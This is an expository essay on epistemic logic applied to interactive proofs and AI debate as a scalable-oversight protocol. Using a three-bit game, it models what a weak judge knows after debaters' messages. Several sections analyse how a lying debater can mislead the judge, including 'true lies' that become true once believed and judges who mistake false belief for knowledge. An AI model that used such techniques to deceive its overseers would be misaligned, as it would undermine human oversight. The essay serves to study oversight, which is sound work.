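# Epistemic logic and what a weak judge can learn from AI debate and interactive proofs

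## Interactive proofs, debate and the logic of knowledge

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic about knowledge and belief. It has a notation for statements such as "the judge knows that the claim is true" or "the judge does not know whether the witness knows it", and rules for deriving such statements from one another. Medieval logicians worked on the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), its modern form began with Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 and is based on Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Computer scientists have done much of the later work.

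A judge who cannot answer a question may have to decide whether to believe parties who can answer it but may be lying. The judge cannot repeat their work. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, start from a current case in which a language model gives a user an argument that the user could not have produced, and the user cannot tell just by reading it whether to accept its conclusion. AI safety researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*, the supervision of a stronger system by a weaker overseer, human or machine. Complexity theorists have studied what a weak party can safely accept from a strong one, and epistemic logicians have studied what somebody knows after hearing a message. So far, hardly anyone has combined the two for AI oversight.

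### Proofs, games and debates

The basic protocol is the *interactive proof*. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined it as an exchange of messages between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier whose running time may grow only as a polynomial in the length of the input. Both may toss coins, and the verifier may keep its tosses secret. The prover tries to convince the verifier that an input x belongs to some set L. The protocol is an interactive proof for L if it meets two conditions, for every constant k and all sufficiently long x:

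- Completeness: if x is in L, the verifier accepts the honest prover's case with probability at least 1 − |x|^(−k), where |x| is the length of x.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, the verifier accepts with probability at most |x|^(−k), whatever machine takes the prover's place.

Because the guarantee holds for "whatever machine" acts as the prover, the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how it works. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the verifier only needs to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

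Their first example shows how this works. A number y is a *quadratic residue* modulo x if it is the remainder when some square is divided by x. The prover claims that y is not a residue. The verifier picks a random number z that shares no factor with x, then secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send z² or z²y, reduced modulo x. The prover must say which of the two it received. If the claim is true, z² is a residue and z²y is not, so a prover with unlimited power can always tell them apart. If the claim is false, both messages are random residues with the same distribution, so the prover can only guess. The probability that the prover passes n such challenges when the claim is false is 2^(−n), which is less than one in a million for n = 20.

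The verifier in this definition carries out every check without error. Because people make mistakes, Zhang and colleagues work with a human verifier who may get a check wrong and an honest model that may answer a fair question badly. They still obtain bounds on both kinds of wrong verdict, but only if they are given bounds on the errors in each round.

Anil and colleagues (2021) proposed the *prover-verifier game* in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Both parties are machine-learning systems that learn their roles. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no problem correctly, while the prover tries to convince it of one particular answer, correct or not. The prover's messages are therefore useful only as far as the verifier can check them. Because the verifier has yet to learn its check, nobody proves beforehand that the check is sound. The hope is that a sound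 check emerges when neither party can gain by changing its strategy. Whether one does depends on the order of play. Anil and colleagues proved that the game has dysfunctional solutions if the prover moves first, and desirable equilibria if the verifier moves first or both move at once.

*AI debate* puts two strong parties before the judge. In the version of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, it runs as follows:

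1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.

Debate is a zero-sum game between two debaters. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Bob's proposal would have chosen Bali, while one who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska. The debate should therefore end only when a debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question,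 but they also offer an analogy from complexity theory in which ideal debaters enable a weak judge to answer very hard questions.

The soundness of an interactive proof protects the verifier against every prover. A debate judge is protected only if the other debater can find the flaw in a false case and has a motive to point it out. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes the judge as in effect having one of the powerful models on its side, but oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model is trustworthy. Zero-sum scoring is supposed to supply the motive, though it cannot make the debater able to find the flaw.

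Two related terms can be confused with debate. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it; experimenters use this as a baseline for debate. In methods called "multi-agent debate", several models discuss a problem and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes multi-agent debate from debate before a judge, and only the latter is a protocol for oversight.

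These definitions all concern what the verifier outputs or who wins, and none has a term for what the verifier or judge *knows* at the end.

### Worlds the judge cannot tell apart

Three hidden bits have eight possible values, from 000 to 111, which is few enough to work through completely. Let m be the claim "most bits are 1".

| m is true | m is false |
|---|---|
| 110, 101, 011, 111 | 000, 100, 010, 001 |

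Suppose the actual bits are 110. Debater A argues for m and debater B argues against it. Both can see the bits. The judge J cannot, but knows the rules of the game, including that the debaters see all the bits.

A *possible-worlds model* of this situation consists of the eight worlds, a record of what is true in each, and for each agent a set of links between the worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. The judge's links join every world to every other and to itself. A debater's links join each world only to itself. The knowledge operator K then has a short definition:

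K_J φ is true at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world that J cannot tell apart from w.

Before anyone speaks, K_J m is false at 110 because the judge cannot rule out 000, where m is false, and K_J ¬m is false because m is true at 110. The judge does know that m holds exactly when at least two bits are 1. It also knows that A knows the answer (K_J (K_A m ∨ K_A ¬m)), because in each of the eight worlds A can see which world it is and so knows either m or ¬m. The judge does not know which of these A knows, and is roughly in the position of anyone who consults an expert.

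If the links stand for being unable to tell worlds apart, they have to run in both directions, every world has a link to itself, and two links in a row imply a direct one. Three principles about knowledge follow:

- Factivity: K_J φ → φ. What the judge knows is true.
- Positive introspection: K_J φ → K_J K_J φ. If the judge knows something, it knows that it knows it.
- Negative introspection: ¬K_J φ → K_J ¬K_J φ. If the judge does not know something, it knows that it does not.

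Most philosophers accept factivity, which implies that persuasion cannot produce knowledge of a falsehood. Suppose the bits were 100 and A persuaded the judge of m. The judge would believe m, but K_J m would be false, because the judge can never exclude the actual world, where m is false.

Negative introspection is far more doubtful, and it causes trouble when the judge has been fooled, which is the case that matters in oversight. Let B_J φ mean that the judge believes φ, and assume that the judge believes whatever it knows and that its beliefs are consistent. Suppose the judge mistakenly believes that it knows φ. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know φ, so it also believes that it does not know φ. Its beliefs then contradict each other, which violates the consistency assumption. Under these principles, therefore, nobody can mistakenly believe that they know something,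 a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Frans Voorbraak (1993). But a judge fooled by a clever debater usually does mistakenly believe that it knows something. Anyone who wants to describe such a judge has to give up one of the principles, and negative introspection, which Hintikka rejected, is the obvious candidate.

Groups of agents call for two further notions. *Distributed knowledge* is what the members of a group would know if they pooled everything. Change the example so that A sees only the first bit and B only the second. At 110 neither of them knows m: A cannot exclude 100, and B cannot exclude 010. Together they can exclude every world except 110 and 111, and m is true in both. In symbols, with R_A and R_B for the two sets of links, D_{A,B} φ is true at w if φ is true at every world to which w has a link in R_A ∩ R_B. *Common knowledge* is much stronger. Let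 E φ mean that everyone in the group knows φ. Then

C φ = E φ ∧ E E φ ∧ E E E φ ∧ …

and so on without end. Equivalently, φ is true at every world that one can reach by any chain of links, whoever the links belong to. In the original three-bit game the judge's links already reach all eight worlds, so the rules of the game are common knowledge among the three and the value of m is not.

Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, illustrate this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads, who can see each other's mud but not their own. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only muddy ones. Each sees the other's mud, so both know that somebody is muddy. But for all Alice knows, her own forehead is clean and Bob sees no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows. If their father says aloud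 that somebody is muddy, the fact becomes common knowledge, even though each of them already knew it. His remark is a public announcement, for which *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) gives the standard operator, read "after φ is truthfully announced, ψ holds".

K has a serious flaw as a description of a weak judge, because it implies that a judge who knows some statements also knows everything that follows logically from them, however long the derivation. Logicians call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. This causes no trouble in the three-bit example, but it does for the verifier with the numbers x and y. Nothing is hidden from that verifier, and whether y is a quadratic residue modulo x is a matter of arithmetic, with the same answer in every possible world. By the definition of K, the verifier therefore knows the answer before the prover sends a message.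 Possible-worlds models can represent a judge's missing information but not its inability to work out what follows from the information it has, and a judge of an AI system will often have both limitations.

### Where the logics come from and how near they are to AI

Epistemic logic came into computer science through distributed systems, networks of processors that can each act only on what they have received. Engineers had long reasoned informally that once the sender has an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can discard its copy. Halpern and Moses made this reasoning exact. In their model, the possible worlds are points in possible runs of the system, and each processor has a *view* at each point, which depends on its starting state and the messages it has sent and received. A processor knows φ at a point if φ holds at every point where it would have the same view.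 This definition extends fairly easily to a debate if the judge's view is the transcript together with whatever the judge knew beforehand. What the judge knows then depends heavily on which runs are possible. A transcript that gives the judge knowledge when all possible runs have honest debaters may give none if the system also contains runs in which liars produce that transcript.

In the same years cryptographers arrived at a different idea of knowledge. A prover can prove that a graph has a Hamiltonian tour, a route that visits each of its points once, by showing the tour. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that this conveys more than the fact that a tour exists. For them, the verifier gains knowledge if it can afterwards compute something that it could not feasibly have computed alone. For Halpern and Moses, a processor knows whatever follows from its view, however much computation is needed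 to derive it, so a verifier that already has the graph would learn nothing about the graph from seeing the tour.

Later logicians brought the traditions closer together. Kramer (2012), in *A Logic of Interactive Proofs (Formal Theory of Knowledge Transfer)*, built a modal logic in which having a proof gives an agent knowledge of what it proves. Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021), in *A logic of interactive proofs*, modelled the prover and the verifier as agents in a logic with explicit names for pieces of evidence, and expressed completeness and soundness as formulas that include probabilities. These two logics come closest to a logic of the weak verifier, but they deal with cryptographic protocols and communication between agents, not AI.

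As of December 2026, there appears to be no published paper that applies dynamic epistemic logic (the logic of how messages change knowledge) or justification logic (the logic of explicit evidence) to AI debate. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) applies the cryptographic notion of knowledge to oversight. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, describes geometrically how two debating models differ in what they know. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) uses epistemic logic, but to examine what standing an AI agent should give to its tools' output. In *Elenchus* (2026), a person defends a position against a sceptical language model with no judge, and the exchange produces a record of which statements the person takes to follow from which. Describing a debate's judge with K and its relatives is therefore a new translation,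 and it is only as well justified as the definitions it uses.

The closest precedent, Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), uses possible worlds but no knowledge operator. It models a debate with a set of worlds, a prior probability over them, and experiments by which the judge learns that the actual world lies in some smaller set. In the paper's "feature debate", a world is a list of features. The debaters see the whole list and take turns revealing one feature at a time, and the judge allows a fixed number of revelations. The three-bit game is nearly a feature debate. The debaters may not lie about a feature, on the ground that an opponent would point out the lie and the judge could test it. Kovařík and Carey prove that if the answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough for the truth to win under optimal play, because either debater can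 reveal every relevant feature alone.

Their judge ends with a probability, though, which is not the same as knowledge. In the three-bit game, the judge starts with a probability of one half for m if all eight worlds are equally likely. In a larger game, revelations might raise that probability to 0.99, but K_J m would still be false if the judge could not rule out every world in which m fails.

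## How a message changes what a judge knows

When a debater truthfully reveals one of the three bits, the judge can rule out some worlds. *Public announcement logic*, which goes back to a 1989 paper by Jan Plaza, describes this step exactly. In its notation, [!φ]ψ means that ψ holds after a truthful announcement of φ.

### Announcements remove worlds

In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), van Ditmarsch gives the standard definition:

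[!φ]ψ is true at a world w if and only if either φ is false at w, or ψ is true at w after we delete every world where φ is false.

The judge's links between the remaining worlds don't change. Suppose again that the bits are 110 and that debater A, who argues for m ("most bits are 1"), makes two true statements.

| A's statement | Worlds left | m holds in |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | all eight | 4 of 8 |
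| "The first bit is 1" | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 3 of 4 |
| "The second bit is 1" | 110, 111 | 2 of 2 |

After the first statement K_J m is still false, because the judge cannot rule out 100. After the second it is true.

One can also work this out without drawing the worlds, using an axiom that reduces knowledge after an announcement to knowledge before it:

[!φ]K_J ψ ↔ (φ → K_J [!φ]ψ)

This formula means that the judge will know ψ after a truthful announcement of φ if and only if, supposing φ is true, the judge already knows that ψ will hold once φ is truthfully announced. If ψ is only about the bits, an announcement can't change whether it is true, so the right-hand side simplifies to φ → K_J(φ → ψ). The first statement therefore lets the judge know m only if the judge already knew "if the first bit is 1, most bits are 1". The judge didn't know this, since 100 is a counterexample, but it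 did know "if the first two bits are 1, most bits are 1", so the two statements together are enough.

A message thus supplies a premise, but the judge must already be able to draw the inference from it. With three bits, the inference is trivial. In a long mathematical argument, a weak judge can't make the inference, but is still modeled as having made it because K assumes logical omniscience.

Similar axioms cover the other connectives, and together they can be used to rewrite any formula with announcements as an equivalent one without them. A judge's knowledge after a series of true messages therefore depends only on the messages and the model it started with.

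### Truths that the judge cannot know

Suppose A says, "Most bits are 1, and you do not know it." In symbols this is m ∧ ¬K_J m, and it is true at 110 at the start. The judge deletes the four worlds where m is false and then knows m, so A's sentence has become false. Philosophers call sentences of this form *Moore sentences*, after G. E. Moore, who discussed the oddity of asserting "p, but I do not believe p". *Bimodal logics with contingency and accident* (2018) proves from axioms that Moore sentences always become false when truthfully announced, while their negations stay true when truthfully announced.

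The judge could not learn m ∧ ¬K_J m from any other source either. If it knew this conjunction, it would know both m and ¬K_J m. But whatever it knows is true, so it would not know m, which is a contradiction.

Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, works out which other sentences behave like this. For a single agent whose knowledge obeys factivity and both introspection principles, the following conditions on a sentence φ are equivalent:

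- The agent can never know φ.
- φ is logically equivalent to "φ, and the agent does not know φ".
- Every truthful announcement of φ removes at least one world.
- If somebody keeps announcing φ for as long as it is true, it becomes false after finitely many announcements.

Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard had proved part of this in 2010. Yamada added the link to Moore sentences in the second condition.

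The last condition covers sentences that are still true after their first announcement. Suppose A says, "There are more 1s than the smallest number of 1s you still consider possible." The judge still considers 000 possible, so the smallest number is 0, and the sentence rules out only 000. A then repeats the sentence. The smallest number is now 1, so the judge rules out 100, 010 and 001, and knows m. A cannot truthfully say it a third time, because the smallest number is now 2 and there are exactly two 1s. The judge learned something each time but never knew the sentence itself. The judge could know it only if it were true in every world the judge considers possible, but it is false in those with the fewest 1s.

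A sentence can mention the judge's ignorance and still be knowable. Yamada's example is a disjunction of two Moore sentences. Applied to the bits, it reads: "The first bit is 1 and you do not know that, or the second bit is 1 and you do not know that." Announcing this removes 000 and 001. In each of the six remaining worlds, at least one of the first two bits is 1, but the judge still does not know which. The sentence therefore remains true in all six, so the judge knows it.

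Unknowable truths also lead to the logician Frederic Fitch's knowability paradox. Suppose that every truth could be known and that some truth p is unknown. Then "p, and nobody knows p" is true, so somebody could know it, which is impossible. Anyone who holds that every truth is knowable must therefore accept that every truth is already known. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) applies this point to quantitative risk management. Sentences of the form "p, and we do not know p" are useful for diagnosis in an audit, but an institution cannot be required to know them about itself as ordinary findings.

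An auditor may know that step 7 of an argument contains an error and that the judge does not know this. Once the auditor says so, the judge can learn about the error, but it can never know that the auditor's whole statement is currently true. Yamada shows that the same thing happens with knowledge about other people's knowledge. A can believe the sentence "A knows m, but for all J knows, A does not", but J cannot.

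With several agents, the equivalences no longer fully hold. In *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026), Yamada constructs a sentence for two agents that changes the model every time it is truthfully announced. Yet in one infinite model, the sentence stays true after any finite number of announcements.

These limits are narrow for oversight, because they concern only what a judge can know about its own ignorance. If a sentence is purely about the bits, the judge knows it is true as soon as somebody truthfully announces it.

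### Messages that may be false

The much more serious limit is that the definition covers only messages announced "truthfully". Suppose the bits are 110 and A says that the third bit is 1. Since φ is false at the actual world, the definition makes [!φ]ψ true for every ψ, so the logic gives no information about a judge who has heard a falsehood. Van Ditmarsch compares the speaker in this logic to a benevolent god, whose revelations listeners accept without question. Van Ditmarsch also points out that "truthful" in the name of the logic means "true", so the logic excludes even an honest speaker who is mistaken. To learn from a message in this way, the judge must already know that it is true, which is usually what a judge of an AI system is trying to find out.

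*Event models*, which Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced in 1998, separate "A said φ" from "φ". An event model lists the events that may have taken place. Each event has a *precondition*, which says in which worlds it can happen, and each agent has links between the events it cannot tell apart. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi (2026), in *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, illustrate this with a letter that reveals whether p is true. Anne may have read it, and Bob cannot tell whether she did. For Bob there are three possible events:

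- Anne leaves the letter unopened, which can happen in any world.
- Anne reads that p is true, which can happen only if p is true.
- Anne reads that p is false, which can happen only if p is false.

To update the model, we pair each world with each event that can happen in it. Two worlds and three events give only four pairs here, because each reading event can happen in only one world. An agent cannot tell two pairs apart if it could distinguish neither their worlds nor their events. So even if Anne left the letter unopened, Bob's state has changed, because he now thinks she may know whether p.

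The reduction axiom changes accordingly. If an event can happen, an agent knows ψ after it if and only if the agent already knows that ψ would hold after every event it cannot distinguish from this one. In a debate, the judge therefore has to consider every reason A might have had for making a statement. The table shows what the judge learns when A says "the first bit is 1", depending on what the judge already knows about A.

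| What the judge already knows about A | Worlds left | m holds in |
|---|---|---|
| A says this only if it is true | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 3 of 4 |
| A lies only if m is false | all except 011 | 3 of 7 |
| A might say this whatever the bits are | all eight | 4 of 8 |

In the middle row, the debater argues for m honestly when m is true and dishonestly when it is false. A's statement then rules out only 011, a world where m is true, so m holds in a smaller proportion of the judge's remaining worlds even though the statement was true and in favour of m.

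In an event model, the judge has to know in which worlds the speaker would send the message, but the speaker doesn't have to be honest. If the judge knows that A always says the opposite of the truth, it learns as much from A saying "the first bit is 0" as it would from an honest A saying "the first bit is 1". It learns less from an unpredictable speaker than from a known liar. In a well-known puzzle, a questioner has to use yes-or-no questions to work out which of three speakers tells the truth, which lies and which answers at random. *A logical treatment of noise* (2022) gives a solution that uses the first of three questions to find a speaker who is not the random one and is therefore "safe to question". This works only because the rules guarantee exactly one speaker of each kind, and the judge of an AI debate has no such guarantee.

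### Judges who believe lies

Event models describe a cautious judge, which treats a message as a possible lie unless its knowledge rules that out. Real listeners often believe what they hear. To model them, van Ditmarsch uses an update that goes back to Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld (1997). This update deletes only the links that lead to worlds where φ is false and keeps the worlds themselves.

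Suppose the bits are 110 and B says that most bits are 0. If the judge believes this, all its links lead to 000, 100, 010 and 001. The actual world 110 is still in the model, but the judge no longer considers it possible. Deleting worlds could not represent this, because the actual world would be deleted too. The operator also has to change from K to B_J, because the judge's attitude is no longer factive.

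Van Ditmarsch classifies speakers by what they believe, not by what is true. A speaker A who says φ is truthful if A believes φ, lying if A believes ¬φ, and bluffing if A believes neither. These definitions leave out the intention to deceive. A listener who believes A responds to all three in the same way, by ruling out every world where A does not believe φ. The listener then believes that A believes φ, but to conclude φ it must also believe that A is right. In the three-bit game, the rules ensure that A's belief is right, because the debaters see all the bits. The judge therefore doesn't need to know anything about A's honesty. It assumes A is honest, and ends up with a false belief if that assumption is wrong.

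Believing a message can also change whether it is true. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2016) distinguishes four kinds of sentence by what happens when a listener believes them.

| Kind | Before and after the announcement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | if true, stays true | "The first bit is 1" |
| Self-refuting | if true, becomes false | "m, and you do not believe m" |
| True lie | if false, becomes true | "m, or you believe m" |
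| Impossible lie | if false, stays false | "The first bit is 1" |

The worrying case is the true lie, a false statement that becomes true when the judge accepts it. Suppose the bits are 1, 0 and 0, so that m, the claim that most bits are 1, is false, and the judge has no opinion about m. A says, "Either most bits are 1 or you believe that they are." This is false, but a judge that accepts it and is aware of having no such belief will conclude that most bits are 1. The judge now believes m, which makes A's sentence true, so anyone who checks the sentence only after the judge has accepted it will miss the lie.

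Van Ditmarsch considers three policies for a listener who hears something it already disbelieves, and none of them makes a good debate judge. Suppose A says only "m" and B replies only "not m". A judge that believes everything it hears will have no links left after B's reply. It then believes every sentence, including contradictions, because B_J φ requires only that φ be true at every world the links lead to, and there are no such worlds. A judge that rejects whatever contradicts its beliefs will side with A, who spoke first, and one that revises its beliefs to fit the latest message will side with B, who spoke last.

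### Beliefs that the judge can take back

Links alone are not enough to revise beliefs consistently. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who believes that she locked her office door. Bob, whom she trusts, tells her that it was open. If her links lead only to worlds where the door was locked, the usual update removes them all, which makes her beliefs inconsistent.

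*Plausibility models* avoid this by ranking the worlds. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it finds most plausible, without ruling out the others. A *hard* update deletes worlds, while a *soft* update only reorders them. *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (Baltag and Smets, 2008) combines plausibility models with event models by ranking the events as well. Its rule gives priority to the new information by ordering the updated worlds according to the ranking of events and using the old ranking of worlds only to break ties.

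Suppose the judge finds all eight worlds equally plausible, and an honest report more plausible than a lie. When A says "the first bit is 1", the four worlds where this is true become the most plausible. When A says "the second bit is 1", 110 and 111 become the most plausible, and the judge believes m. It still does not know m, because the messages have not ruled out any world. If B replies that the second bit is 0, and the judge trusts B's report in the same way, 100 and 101 become the most plausible and the judge gives up its belief in m.

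In this logic Baltag and Smets define *safe belief*, which is stronger than belief but weaker than K. An agent safely believes φ if φ is true in every world that it finds at least as plausible as the actual one. Safe belief is factive, since the actual world is as plausible as itself. It does not obey negative introspection, which makes it suitable for describing a judge that a debater has fooled. Suppose the bits are 100, and A says truthfully that the first bit is 1 and then falsely that the second is 1. The judge believes m, which is false, so the belief is not safe. But the belief would be safe in 110 and 111, the two worlds the judge finds most plausible, so the judge believes that it safely believes m. It mistakenly thinks that it knows m. Under the usual principles, an agent cannot make this mistake about K.

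The judge only needs to start with a ranking in which honesty is more plausible than lying. This requirement is weak, so the result is weak too. If the ranking is wrong, the judge's beliefs may be false until somebody corrects them.

Even these models cannot describe one ordinary move in a debate, raising doubt about a claim. Suppose Bob had told Alice only that her door *might* be open. She would probably stop believing that it was locked without coming to believe anything new about it. Belardinelli and Zhang argue that plausibility updates cannot, in a precise sense, produce this change. Their own logic uses ordinary links instead: if an agent believes φ and hears that φ might be false, the update adds some worlds where φ is false to those the agent considers possible. A debater who says "step 7 may not follow" is trying to have this effect on a judge.

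### Knowledge from outside, belief from inside

Van Ditmarsch analyses a riddle that shows what deception is like for the person deceived. Anne and Bill each hear a whole number (0 or higher) in private, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne's is 2 and Bill's is 3, so Anne thinks that Bill has 1 or 3, and Bill thinks that Anne has 2 or 4.

1. Anne says, truthfully, "I do not know your number." If she had 0, she would know that Bill had 1, so now everyone can rule out 0.
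2. Bill says, "I know your number." This is a lie. But if Bill had 1, it would be true, since he could now rule out 0 and conclude that Anne had 2.
3. Anne believes him, concludes that he has 1, and says, "I know your number."
4. Bill now really does know her number. With 4 she would have expected him to have 3 or 5, and she would have seen that he was lying. So she has 2.

Anne is honest and reasons perfectly, but her belief is false. She reports it as knowledge because she can't distinguish it from knowledge. Only Bill and a reader who can see both numbers can tell that it is false.

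A judge that believes a debater cannot tell from its own state whether that belief is true. Suppose debater A says that the first two of three bits are 1. If the judge believes A, it considers exactly 110 and 111 possible, whether the bits are 110 and A is telling the truth or the bits are 100 and A is lying about the second. The person who writes down the model can see the actual bits, and so can say that the judge's belief is true in the first case and false in the second.

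The modeller also decides what A could have done, and this choice matters here just as the set of possible runs does for Halpern and Moses. In the debate with bits 110, K_J m holds at the end if A can make only true statements, but fails if the judge cannot rule out that A would say the same things falsely. To justify using the first model, the judge needs some reason why a lying A could not have produced the same transcript.

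## Two speakers with opposed aims

Public announcement logic describes the effect of a given message. A debater has to find a message with the effect it wants, while an opponent looks for one with the opposite effect. *Arbitrary*, *group* and *coalition announcement logic* extend public announcement logic so that it can express that a suitable message exists.

### What somebody could announce

In arbitrary announcement logic, ⟨!⟩ψ means that ψ holds after some true announcement. If the three bits are 110, ⟨!⟩K_J m is true, because announcing "the first two bits are 1" would let the judge know m. If they are 100, it is false, because no announcement can make the judge know something false. The announcement may not contain ⟨!⟩, since that would make the definition circular. *To Be Announced* (van Ditmarsch 2020) explains that ⟨!⟩(K_J φ ∨ K_J ¬φ) holds for every φ, so some announcement can always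 settle φ for the judge. If φ is a Moore sentence, the announcement settles it by making it false.

These announcements have no specified speaker. Group announcement logic assigns them to speakers, who can announce only what they know. For a group G, ⟨G⟩ψ means that the members of G can simultaneously each announce something they know so that ψ holds afterward. Suppose that A sees only the first bit, B sees only the second, and the bits are 110. Then ⟨{A,B}⟩K_J m is true, but neither A nor B alone could bring the judge to know m.

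Coalition announcement logic adds the opponents:

All agents speak at once, and each announces something they know. The formula ⟨[G]⟩ψ is true at a world w if and only if the members of G can choose their announcements so that ψ is true at w afterwards, whatever the other agents announce.

The formula ⟨[A]⟩K_J m therefore means that the honest debater A can say something true that leaves the judge knowing m, whatever true reply B makes. Nobody appears to have applied the operator to AI debate, but it translates directly.

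Opponents do have some power in this logic. Alechina, van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out in *The Expressivity of Quantified Group Announcements* that when a group wants somebody to remain ignorant, an outsider can defeat it by speaking. In an example from *Coalition and Group Announcement Logic* (2018), Ann and Bob can stay silent to keep Cath from learning that p is false. Ann and Cath together cannot prevent her from learning it, because Bob can announce it.

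The operator has everyone speak at once, whereas debaters take turns. This changes the meaning, so ⟨[A]⟩ψ is not equivalent to "A can say something after which ψ holds whatever the others say next", although van Ditmarsch had conjectured that it was. A's announcement can remove the only difference between two situations, and the others can then no longer describe that difference, though they could have done so while A was speaking. The counterexample has a complicated goal about who is still uncertain of what.

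### How hard it is to predict success

Suppose that the designer of a debate wants to know whether an honest debater could ever succeed under some specification. For a formula in one of these logics, this is the *satisfiability* problem: is there any model in which the formula is true? Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and French (2024), in *The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements*, prove that no program can solve it in general for any of the three logics if there are two or more agents. With a single agent, it is decidable. (Their 2024 version corrects an error in the original 2016 proof.)

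The proof uses the tiling problem, which is the problem of deciding whether copies of a given finite set of square tiles with coloured edges can fill an infinite grid so that touching edges match. No program answers this correctly for every set. For each set of tiles, Ågotnes and colleagues write a formula that is satisfiable exactly if the tiles fill the grid. One agent cannot tell apart the worlds that represent the parts of a single square, and the other cannot tell apart those that represent two touching edges. *Satisfiability of Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Common Knowledge is Σ¹₁-hard* (2023) shows that adding common knowledge makes satisfiability Σ¹₁-hard, which puts it much further from being solvable than the tiling problem.

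The problem is easier for a designer who already has a finite model of the debate. Checking whether a formula is true in that model is *PSPACE-complete* for all three logics, so a program can do it with memory polynomial in the size of the input, though possibly not in a reasonable time. For coalition announcements, Galimullin, Alechina and van Ditmarsch also found a special "positive" case that takes only polynomial time (*Model Checking for Coalition Announcement Logic*).

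*Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) studies a game that looks more like a debate. Two parties who know everything take turns choosing actions from a given list, while passive agents watch and update their knowledge. One party tries to reach a goal such as K_J m, and the other tries to prevent it. If all actions are public announcements, deciding whether the first party has a winning strategy is PSPACE-complete. Without the second party, the problem is NP-complete, which is probably easier. With arbitrary event models, the problem is undecidable. These results describe how hard it is for an outsider to predict the winner, not which questions a debate can answer.

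### Why a truthful opponent cannot interfere

The following result and the worked example after it are not from the literature on these logics, but they take only a few steps to derive. Assume that every announcement is true, that speakers may say as much as they like, and that the judge reasons perfectly. Let φ be a plain fact, meaning a sentence that does not mention anyone's knowledge.

1. An announcement only deletes worlds. The worlds the judge considers possible afterwards are therefore among those it considered possible before.
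2. Deleting worlds does not change whether φ is true in the worlds that remain.
3. So if the judge knew φ before an announcement, it still knows φ afterwards. In symbols, K_J φ → [!ψ]K_J φ, for every ψ.
4. If A knows φ and says so, φ is true in every remaining world, and the judge knows φ. Anything B says at the same time only deletes more worlds.

It follows that K_A φ → ⟨[A]⟩K_J φ, so if A knows φ, A can bring J to know it whatever anybody else says. More generally, ⟨[A]⟩K_J φ is equivalent to ⟨A⟩K_J φ, so A can succeed against an opponent exactly when A could succeed without one. It also doesn't matter here whether B speaks at the same time as A or later.

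van Ditmarsch reports the general fact behind step 3. Announcements preserve every *positive* sentence, one built from plain facts with "and", "or" and "knows". "The judge knows that A knows m" is positive and therefore safe, but "the judge does not know m" is not. *Positive Announcements* (2018) develops a version of arbitrary announcement logic in which ⟨!⟩ ranges only over positive sentences. Model checking remains PSPACE-complete even then.

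Even if A doesn't know φ, it can tell the judge everything it does know. When each world has its own description, as with the bits, the judge then ends up knowing φ if and only if φ is distributed knowledge between A and the judge. If B also tells the judge everything it knows, the condition becomes that φ is distributed knowledge among all three. A second speaker can therefore help by knowing more, but its opposition to the first adds nothing.

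For an opponent to matter to a judge's knowledge of plain facts, at least one of the assumptions has to fail:

- Speakers may lie. B can then expose A's false statements, or contradict the true ones.
- The rules may ration messages. B can then waste part of the ration.
- The judge may be limited. It may then need B to point out a flaw that a perfect reasoner would have seen.

The opponent may be the reason the first assumption holds, which is why Kovařík and Carey could leave lies out of their model. The result is therefore not an argument against having an opponent.

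### One bit each

Now suppose each side must truthfully reveal exactly one of the three bits. A goes first, and B must reveal a different bit. A argues that most of the bits are 1, and B argues that most are 0.

| Actual bits | A reveals | B reveals | Worlds left | m holds in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | first bit is 1 | third bit is 1 | 101, 111 | 2 of 2 |
| 110 | first bit is 1 | third bit is 0 | 100, 110 | 1 of 2 |
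| 100 | first bit is 1 | third bit is 0 | 100, 110 | 1 of 2 |
| 000 | first bit is 0 | third bit is 0 | 000, 010 | 0 of 2 |

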